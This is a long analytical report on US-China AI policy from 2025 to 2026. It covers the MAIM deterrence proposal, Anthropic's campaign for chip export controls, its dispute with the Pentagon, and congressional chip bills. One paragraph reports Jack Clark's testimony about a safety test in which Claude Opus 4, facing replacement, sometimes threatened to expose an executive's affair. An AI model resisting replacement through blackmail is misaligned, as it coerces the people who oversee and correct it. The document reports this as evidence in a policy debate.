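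The risk of war could also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney noted that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer to risk American domination than to risk war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes a more favourable view of deterrence, but warns that it would be dangerous for countries to protect their projects so well that only missile strikes could stop them. One LessWrong reader expected any government that understood the plan to move its computers deep underground.

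Hendrycks and Khoja answered that critics were blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argued that the threat was useful even if a rival went ahead, because protecting a project diverts resources from research and reveals the rival's intentions. They hoped to delay superintelligence for some years while states built a system of verification, which is a more modest and more plausible goal than preventing a bid for dominance.

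Oscar Delaney later estimated how likely the strategy was to work. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, assumed that the United States was ahead and broke the argument into three steps:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, Chinese sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
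| If both happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney treated as the chance that MAIM would slow AI by at least six months. By his own definitions, the first two steps are enough to produce that delay, and their combined probability is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. The other 17% is the chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down, which is the most dangerous outcome.

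Two of the RAND critics later helped to develop alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favoured mutual restraint and reassurance over threats of preventive war. Karl Mueller worked with Frelinger on a "rideout" strategy, which relies on resilience instead.

### Would superintelligence bring military dominance?

The paper's case for sabotage depends heavily on the belief that superintelligence could let one country defeat all others. An essay on the EA Forum disputed this in early 2025, in response to similar claims by Aschenbrenner and Amodei. It argued mainly that countries fight most wars for limited aims and with limited resources. The American economy was nearly 1,200 times the size of Afghanistan's, and the United States spent $2.3 trillion on the war there, yet it withdrew in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. Better technology had not given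 the United States the political will to keep fighting.

This is a good argument against seeking the largest possible lead for its own sake. It is weaker against MAIM, because a government that fears for its survival is not thinking about a limited war, and the essay accepted that technology would be critical in a total war.

Nuclear weapons are a more serious obstacle. Hendrycks conceded that a superintelligent AI would probably have to undermine nuclear deterrence to give its owner complete power, and called this "a high bar". Delaney pointed out that governments can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, and that an attack that disabled most of a country's arsenal could still leave dozens of warheads. He and Wildeford also thought that China, which they estimated was about six months behind in 2025, might stay close or steal what it lacked.

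A defender of the paper replied under their article that six months could become a large military advantage if AI began to improve itself quickly. That is possible, but the case then depends heavily on a rapid intelligence explosion. If progress stays gradual and China keeps up, neither country has much reason to sabotage the other.

Deterrence depends as much on what governments believe as on what superintelligence can do. The EA Forum essay, like Aschenbrenner's other critics, warned that talk of a national-security threat could help create one. A LessWrong moderator who otherwise admired the paper similarly complained that it presented the outcomes it favored as inevitable and seemed intended as a self-fulfilling prophecy. If the paper persuaded Beijing that an American lead would be fatal, China would have more reason to hold back, but also more reason to race or attack.

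### What the authors gave up, and what they did next

Hendrycks gave up a general halt to the development of more powerful AI, the most obvious policy for someone who fears extinction. He, Schmidt and Wang thought a moratorium would be unstable because either the United States or China could break it. Hendrycks also endorsed military uses of AI that many safety advocates would oppose. In return, Schmidt and Wang accepted that the United States should not seek a monopoly on superintelligence and that China should be able to see and disrupt American projects.

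Their concession was large in principle, but they gave up little in practice in 2025. The paper did not require American companies to stop their current work, and Wang had never asked for a monopoly on superintelligence in his letter to Trump, so he could support the paper without withdrawing any of his five recommendations.

Working with hawks may also have made it easier for Hendrycks to discuss military force, a subject other safety advocates put pressure on people to avoid. In 2023 MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had written in TIME that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. According to the LessWrong moderator, some people in AI policy considered this one of the worst things anyone had done for their cause, and others avoided the subject for fear of seeming irresponsible. A commenter from the Washington policy world was puzzled, because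 people there would find it stranger to call AI a major threat but rule out force.

Hendrycks kept closely to the plan. In September 2025 he and Khoja still opposed a race for dominance, which they said other states could consider an act of war, and they put more emphasis on inspections and enforceable agreements. Schmidt's public position was also compatible with the plan. In August 2025 he and Selina Xu argued in The New York Times that Silicon Valley was too preoccupied with AGI and should pay more attention to using existing AI, as China was doing.

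A month after the paper appeared, Wang returned to his earlier theme. In *Statement by Alexandr Wang*, Wang (2025) told a House committee how the United States could "stay ahead of China" in a global race for AI leadership. In June he left Scale AI to lead Meta's new superintelligence laboratory. The paper opposed a national bid for dominance but allowed companies to keep developing AI, so the move did not directly contradict it. But if such a laboratory handed its research over entirely to AI systems, it would cross the red line that Wang and his co-authors had proposed.

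## Anthropic's campaign for chip controls, 2025 to mid-2026

Dario Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough. From January 2025, Anthropic campaigned for tighter limits on China's access to chips. Its executives argued, as hawks did, that the Chinese government would misuse powerful AI. They also argued that an American lead would leave time for safety precautions. The company stood to gain if Chinese competitors fell behind.

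### The DeepSeek argument

Two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Amodei published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* in The Wall Street Journal with Matt Pottinger, a China hawk who had been Trump's deputy national security adviser. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. They wanted strong export controls to keep the United States ahead.

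Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that performed about as well as one OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and some people concluded that the chip controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls now mattered more. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability fell about fourfold a year. He also estimated that V3, the model underlying R1, was weaker than American models from a year earlier, and that a model at its level would take about half as much spending to train. Together, these two factors would make V3 about eight times cheaper to train than those American models, and he thought DeepSeek had saved no more than that.

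Companies put such savings into better models, so he thought cheaper training made each chip more valuable. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, the world would be "bipolar", and China's industrial strength might give it a military lead. Otherwise the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and the United States and its allies might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

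Amodei called the controls "existentially important", but he described the danger as Chinese power and did not mention loss of control. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up his aim as all-powerful AI owned by Americans instead of Chinese.

### Six months out of two years

In February Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he had come to support the controls after the safety community, himself included, had warned for years about racing. Amodei replied that he still feared a race, especially one in which the two countries were evenly matched and neither could slow down without falling behind. If the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and stay ahead. It could also gain a lead by speeding up, but that would leave less time to make its systems safe. He admitted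 that the plan might be futile.

Like Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" part of a lead, this depends on somebody making the leader slow down. Amodei's answer was legislation, because Congress can bind every American company at once, while nobody can bind both the United States and China. He was sceptical of a deal with Beijing, and told people who wanted a pause that they first needed to find compelling evidence of danger.

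Jack Clark, another co-founder, gave both reasons to a House committee in June. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) called winning the race "necessary but not sufficient". He described a test in which Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's best model at the time, worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs it threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said the United States could manage such risks at home but not in China.

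American regulators have no authority over Chinese laboratories, but the test was no evidence that American companies had the problem under control. The model that attempted blackmail was American, and Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly. His evidence on misuse was better. DeepSeek's updated R1 refused 4 of 24 dangerous questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13.

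Clark also asked for 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027 and for federal agencies to adopt AI faster. Both would speed up American AI, and Amodei had said that speeding it up would leave less time to be careful.

### How old was the view?

Amodei told ChinaTalk that he had long believed America should stay ahead of China, but had only recently started talking about it. At a Council on Foreign Relations event that spring, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he dated part of the idea to 2019 and 2020, when Anthropic's future founders were working on the scaling laws and realised that AI would probably have serious consequences for national security.

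These recollections date from 2025, when the view was already useful to him. A person can also see that AI matters to national security without wanting an American lead. The public record from before 2021, which includes Amodei's 2017 warning about a race, points more towards restraint. In its 2018 charter, published while Amodei and Clark worked there, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, without requiring that the project be American.

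Oliver Habryka's informants said that Anthropic had long cited the need to beat China, which gives Amodei's account some support. If he already held the view privately, he did not get it from the Washington campaign of 2025. But safety advocates could not argue with his reasons while he kept them to himself.

### Customers, testimony and nuclear weapons

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced in September that the company would no longer serve businesses more than 50% owned by companies based in China, wherever those businesses operated. Chinese law could force such customers to share data or work with the intelligence services. They might also use Claude to train rival models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this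 the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. The policy might cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025).

In December Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee. He had been one of the White House officials behind the controls of October 2022. In his *Statement for the Record* (Chhabra, 2025), he criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly and asked for "as large of a lead as possible", the phrase Jake Sullivan had used in 2022. He opposed selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China and wanted tighter limits on chipmaking equipment and its servicing. On safety, he mainly complained that Chinese laboratories published little about their tests. He did not suggest using the lead to slow down.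 Anthropic, a safety-focused company, had hired a hawk, and such a hire can change what a company says even if nobody inside it changes their mind.

Chhabra also wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips through the cloud. In February Amodei had considered such a ban less urgent, because the owner of the chips could cut off a customer at once. But he accepted that the customer would keep any model it had already trained. That matters to anyone who wants a long American lead, including people who want it for safety.

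In January 2026, as the Trump administration moved to allow H200 sales to China, Amodei told an interviewer in Davos that the plan was "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). He repeated the comparison in an essay that month. The comparison is exaggerated, because a nuclear weapon has one use and is ready when it arrives, while most buyers of AI chips are companies that want them for ordinary business. Uranium enrichment equipment would be a closer match, since it can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb.

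In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked those he feared might use AI to seize or keep power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies, including his own, fourth. He wanted to arm democracies with AI, but "carefully and within limits".

### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic made its fullest case in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May. Trump was visiting China that day, and Congress was debating chip controls, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* pointed out. The paper describes two versions of 2028, the year by which Anthropic expected AI to be transforming the economy and the balance of power:

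| | Washington tightens the controls | Washington leaves or loosens them |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | American models are 12–24 months ahead, and the lead is growing | Chinese models are a few months behind |
| World market | Chinese AI companies compete only in a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Security | American and allied defenders use better AI to keep Chinese hackers out | China adopts AI faster and gains access to critical systems in most countries |
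| Rules for AI | Democracies set them | Authoritarian governments shape them |

Anthropic proposed three sets of measures to bring about the first version. The American government would stop chip smuggling, restrict the use of American chips in foreign data centres, and close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It would punish Chinese companies that copy American models and help American laboratories share information about them. It would also promote exports of American AI.

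Anthropic made the familiar safety argument that a close race discourages precautions, and added that governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It reported that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results the year before. It also expected China to be more willing to discuss safety if the United States had a large advantage.

But in the favourable scenario, nobody uses the lead to slow down. American companies keep releasing much more capable models, and the gap widens. Democracies get "breathing room" to write rules, but the paper does not describe the six months of safety work that Amodei had mentioned to ChinaTalk.

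In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that outside experts test the most powerful models for loss of control and three other dangers, and that the government be able to block their release. Such a law could help ensure that developers used the time gained from an American lead to make their models safer. The essay also proposed a coalition of democracies much like the one in Amodei's 2024 entente strategy, and endorsed two bills on export controls. Amodei thanked Jason Matheny, CSET's founder, for comments on a draft.

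### Huawei's output and the length of the lead

According to the 2028 paper, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The figures match those of McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Chris McGuire had worked with Chhabra on the controls of 2022, so he was hardly a neutral source. But Anthropic used his high estimates, which assume that Huawei makes twice as many chips as he thought likely. Others reached similar results:

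| Source | Huawei's output in 2026 |
|---|---|
| McGuire, high estimate | 4% of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, middle estimate | Under 3% of Nvidia's |
| Epoch AI, a research group | Under 4% of Nvidia's, and 6% at most |
| Institute for Progress, quoted by Feith | 1–2% of American output |

Epoch AI expected Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a chip from 2022. It expected Nvidia's own output to be equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei was mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If it had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

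SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* was more optimistic about Huawei, estimating that China's advanced factories could make tens of millions of AI processors a year if they made nothing else. But these would be bare silicon, and each would still need memory.

*On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, associates stricter American controls with faster Chinese chip production. Anthropic answered this kind of argument by saying that Beijing had begun spending heavily on chips years before the controls. That makes it harder to blame the controls for China's progress, but they could still have sped it up.

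Huawei's output is also only part of China's supply, because Chinese companies import, smuggle and rent American chips. The 2028 paper cites a study that puts the American advantage at about 11 to 1 if Washington tightens the controls, much less than the 25 to 1 that Huawei's 4% implies.

If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a Chinese laboratory with an eleventh of the compute would need about 21 months to match today's best American model. If its compute also grew fourfold a year, it would need about 10 months, because the two gains multiply to sixteenfold. To keep China at least 12 months behind, the controls would have to keep its compute from growing more than about 2.75-fold a year. That looks possible if Huawei is China's main source of chips, since Epoch AI expected the company's chip production to roughly double in 2026. These rough estimates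 leave out copying, which would shorten the lead, and any help that American companies get from their own AI, which would lengthen it.

By mid-2026 the American lead had not grown. Amodei put DeepSeek 7–10 months behind in January 2025, and Clark put it about 6 months behind that June. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that American models were at least several months ahead. Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January 2026 that China was just months behind.

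Anthropic took Huawei's weakness as evidence that the controls worked and the strength of Chinese models as evidence that they had gaps. Both conclusions may be true, but a company that reasons this way will ask for tighter controls whatever happens. Amodei did at least make a testable prediction, that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of advanced chips.

### Smuggling and copying

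The evidence for smuggling is substantial. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server company, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. In January 2025 Amodei thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. If the charges are true, this group alone diverted a quarter of the amount he thought would be hard to hide.

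Anthropic also complained that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. It grouped this with smuggling as "illicit and evasive" access, but acknowledged that export law covers the sale of chips and not their use from abroad. Companies that rent chips this way are not smugglers, though changing the law might be sensible.

Anthropic's other charge was distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, The Decoder reported. OpenAI and Google also condemned the practice. The copying was extensive by these numbers, but they don't measure how much of the Chinese models' ability came from it. Anthropic asked Congress to clarify that such copying is illegal, which suggests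 the law was unclear.

### Who would profit

Anthropic would profit from the scenario it recommended for 2028. Its Chinese competitors would lose most of the world market, and the US government would help stop them from copying Claude. Chhabra also asked Congress to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced models across the AI sector, which would make Anthropic's American rivals give up the customers it had already turned away. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that chip production was limiting how fast companies could build data centres. A ban on sales to China leaves more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic.

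Other evidence counts against a purely commercial explanation. Chhabra said that by turning away Chinese-owned customers, Anthropic had put national security ahead of its "near-term profit interest". The lost revenue partly supports that claim, though the ban may also have protected the company from copying. Attacking the H200 sales was riskier, because Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) noted that Nvidia was a major investor in the company. Two months earlier, Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026). Chip controls also help OpenAI and Google, so they give Anthropic no advantage over its closest rivals.

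Chip controls mostly suited both Anthropic's financial interests and its convictions, so its support for them is weak evidence of which mattered more. Its support for domestic safety rules is more informative, because a government able to block a new Claude model could cost the company a great deal.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had worked hard to become a supplier to the American security services. Clark told Congress in June 2025 that all 18 intelligence agencies were using versions of Claude built for national security work. But the company wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

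In his June essay, Amodei accepted that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies. But he wanted to ban their use at home and to stop the government from buying Americans' data in bulk for surveillance. These limits follow from the fear behind his China policy, that AI could let a government control its people without their cooperation.

On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the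 law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

Anthropic had argued for American dominance for twenty months, but the Pentagon still did not trust it. If the company had wanted only the government's favour, it could have dropped its conditions. Most of the judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning is awkward for safety advocates, because developers need the same ability to correct a model that misbehaves.

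## The fight over chip sales to China, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic belonged to a coalition that wanted to keep advanced American chips out of China. Its main opponents were Nvidia and, much of the time, the Trump administration, which withdrew one major rule in May 2025 and later allowed sales of chips that earlier controls had blocked. The coalition turned to Congress, where leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to put three of the coalition's bills into the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), though none of the three requires American AI developers to make their systems safer.

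### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule on the spread of AI technology, usually called the Diffusion Rule. Chips were reaching China through other countries, so the rule set limits for the whole world:

- Eighteen close allies, including Britain and Japan, could buy American AI chips almost freely.
- Most other countries, including Poland, Portugal and Mexico, could import only a limited amount of computing power without special approval.
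- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out.

The rule also limited exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Safety advocates could value it even apart from China, because it gave Washington some say over large AI data centres almost anywhere.

Two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, complained that nearly 200 pages of regulation were keeping American technology even from close partners. In a post quoted by Zvi, Sacks cited a New York Times article by Selina Xu and Eric Schmidt and argued that the country whose technology spreads fastest would win. Two months earlier, Schmidt had put his name to Hendrycks's plan, which called for stronger enforcement of export controls.

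Zvi accepted that some countries deserved better treatment and that a simpler rule might work. But he thought the partners Sacks had in mind were mostly Gulf states trying to buy influence, along with countries such as Malaysia from which chips would leak to China.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision of the controls blocked the A800. By Nvidia's specifications, the H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a speed score of 2,368 (148 × 16), just under the 2,400 at which a chip of its density needed a licence. The H20 is slow at training models, but its fast memory makes it good at running them. The H200, which Nvidia did not design for China, scores about 15,800, more than three times the general limit of 4,800.

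Washington changed its policy on both chips:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The administration requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales |
| July 2025 | It tells Nvidia that it will grant licences |
| August 2025 | Nvidia agrees to pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow H200 sales in return for 25% |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department issues a rule for licensing the H200 case by case |

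Khawam (2026) observed in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the administration had upended a years-long agreement between both parties to restrict China's access to the best chips. A payment to the government did not reduce the military danger that hawks saw in the sales.

Beijing was also reluctant to buy. In the summer of 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from using it. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) mentions documents showing that the administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. But by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips had brought in $2.4 billion there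 in the latest quarter.

### Four bills

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the first attempt to overrule the administration. His GAIN AI Act would have required chip sellers to fill orders from American customers before selling advanced AI chips to China. The Senate passed it as part of the 2025 defence bill, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the final text. Banks later complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting him. According to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the H200 rule of January 2026 kept the act's core principles.

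Three other bills got further:

| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones | Not law, though the H200 rule adopted some of its ideas |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations | In the planned defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote use of advanced chips, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for others | In the planned defence bill |
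| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing in China of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, after giving allies 150 days to adopt similar controls | In the planned defence bill |

The AI OVERWATCH Act would write the January 2026 policy into law. Commerce could still license the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell, for sale to China if it certified that the sale would not reduce American supply, break existing controls or help unauthorised users reach chips remotely. The bill would therefore allow sales of a chip far above the limit set by the Biden administration, although hawks presented the bill as a crackdown.

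The MATCH Act comes closest to what Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn proposed at CSET in 2020, because it restricts chipmaking equipment, which they considered a better target than chips. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators weakened the bill to allow this with American permission.

Senate negotiators put the three bills into their draft of the defence bill in July 2026. A Chinese embassy spokesman warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) argued that passing the defence bill without these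 provisions would protect American technology and avoid harming the chip industry.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, approved them on 3 December. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that a few days later Banks was still urging the Senate to pass them.

### How a location check works

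One method of locating chips in the debate over the Chip Security Act is to time their replies to a trusted server. The server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of *t* seconds means that the chip is at most 150,000 × *t* kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network also causes delays. A smuggler could cheat by extracting the chip's key and using it to reply from a device closer to the server.

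The bill doesn't require this method. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, found that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 would let Commerce choose among about four kinds of mechanism, including a "periodic" audit at the buyer's premises. Rehman pointed out that a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits. Commerce would also have a year to impose the requirement, up from six months in the original bill of May 2025. Rehman suspected that the chip industry had obtained this delay, which is a serious loss for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

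Nvidia had publicly resisted building tracking into its chips. Privately, it told Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, that the requirements were technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report listed by Newsroom America. By the end of November 2026, the dispute over whether tracking was possible had ended. Nvidia still had an interest in who controlled the tracking, and it was requiring some foreign cloud companies to install its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

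### The coalition

Two groups that want safeguards on AI campaigned for the bills. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's organisation, published its first article in favour of the Chip Security Act in September 2025 and formally endorsed the bill in March 2026. The fund called chip smuggling one of the most urgent gaps in national security and said diverted chips were helping China simulate missiles and watch Uyghurs. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, endorsed all three bills. In *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Rocco announced the endorsement as a step towards "protecting America's competitive edge in AI".

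Hawks could have written either statement. The Center for AI Safety had warned of human extinction in 2023, but its lobbyists argued for the bill by talking about missiles and surveillance. Hendrycks, though, had published a safety argument for tracking chips before the campaign began, as part of his plan to keep them from terrorists and rogue states.

The coalition in Congress was bipartisan. Senator Jim Banks introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act with Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts and Democrats Elizabeth Warren, Catherine Cortez Masto and Jeanne Shaheen. In *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), published by his office, Banks described an "AI arms race" whose winner would decide the future of military superiority. Safety advocates had spent years warning against describing AI development this way, but some now supported his bill.

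The groups also worked through letters and elections. In 2025 a coalition of national-security experts, including former officials, wrote to congressional leaders in support of the GAIN AI Act, and ARI publicised the letter in MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group co-founded by ARI's president, Brad Carson. Its spending supported both chip export controls and safety rules for American developers, which the bills in Congress kept separate.

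Some supporters had commercial reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) reported that Microsoft backed a revised GAIN AI Act. Microsoft is a large buyer of chips, and the act would have put its orders ahead of those from Chinese customers.

In a survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute published in December 2026, 57% of respondents agreed with the coalition in supporting strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China, and 36% opposed them. Because this position was popular, the groups' endorsements alone are weak evidence of how strongly they believed in the bills.

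### The case for selling American chips

Sacks and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that sales would help America win the AI race. Most AI developers program with CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips, and switching to another company's chips takes time and money. Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips therefore stay dependent on an American supplier. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted them to become "addicted" to American technology.

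Supporters of the sales also argue that if Washington bans them, Huawei will get the customers and could spend their money on better chips to sell abroad later. At a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, and that the controls had given Chinese competitors the energy and government support to develop faster.

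By December 2026 Huang was putting his case in patriotic terms. He told the Senate Banking Committee that America had to win the global AI competition and would do best if the world's AI ran on American technology (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also said that the United States should get the most advanced chips first. The GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had helped to defeat a year earlier, would have required this by law.

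Some hawks agreed with him about exports. American Global Strategies is a consultancy founded by Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term. Its paper *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* describes the Chinese Communist Party as a dangerous adversary that wants to dominate AI, but warns that attempts to slow China down are likely to backfire. It argues that controls will hurt China less and America more as Chinese substitutes improve. It suggests that controls on general-purpose AI technology "may already have outlived their usefulness", and would keep only narrow ones under the president's authority. It also calls for light regulation at home, so its supporters would be poor partners for anyone seeking safety rules.

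Flynn and Khan had used part of this argument in 2020 to defend civilian chip sales, but they also supported a ban on selling China chipmaking machines. If China can buy both American chips and the machines, it can use the chips while it learns to make its own.

The claim of dependence also assumes that China is willing to depend on Nvidia. Beijing's discouragement of H20 purchases suggests that it isn't, and that it will buy American chips only until Chinese ones are good enough. Zvi objected to a related argument, that Washington should lift the controls because Chinese companies were competing well despite them. He compared this to a Chinese joke that America should sanction China's men's football team to make it play better.

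Nvidia's falling market share is weak evidence that the controls failed, since a ban on its best chips would reduce its share even if Huawei made no progress. Huang needs to show that China makes more good chips than it would have without the ban. In the short term, shortages of memory and equipment limit Huawei's output more than a lack of customers does. Over time, steady demand could help pay to fix both shortages, so his argument becomes stronger if the controls on equipment fail.

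### Smuggling and Huang's testimony

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimated that smugglers sent 140,000 advanced chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024. That was also the median estimate in a 2025 study by CNAS, but CNAS thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If the chips were all as powerful as H100s, 140,000 of them would equal about a sixth of the computing power that Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce in 2026, and 10,000 would equal about 1%.

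Huang had long maintained that nobody was diverting Nvidia's best chips to China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first public admission.

Senators asked mainly about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore. Huang said he had learned in 2024 that the American government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Nvidia later inspected Megaspeed's data centres and got the impression that Megaspeed did not want certain boxes examined. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

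The testimony confirmed that smuggling happens but included no estimate of its scale. Huang said no company could stop it alone, which supports the case for the Chip Security Act, though he may not have intended that. He also defended Nvidia's earlier claim that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. That may be true of weapons already in service, but a military can train a model on smuggled chips without relying on further supplies.

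Huang had briefly lost his job in November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He told senators that he had given her no confidential information and had not believed she was a spy. The scandal strengthened the coalition. That month Commerce issued a rule to close a loophole in the chip controls, which was the first policy response to the scandal, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026). But the three bills had entered the Senate's draft in July, so the coalition had won much of its support before the scandal began.

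### What the controls achieve

Legal sales could matter more than smuggling. In October 2025 ARI publicised research by the Institute for Progress on the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia hoped to sell in China. The institute estimated that exporting the chip could shrink America's advantage in computing power from 31-to-1 to less than 4-to-1, or even give China the advantage.

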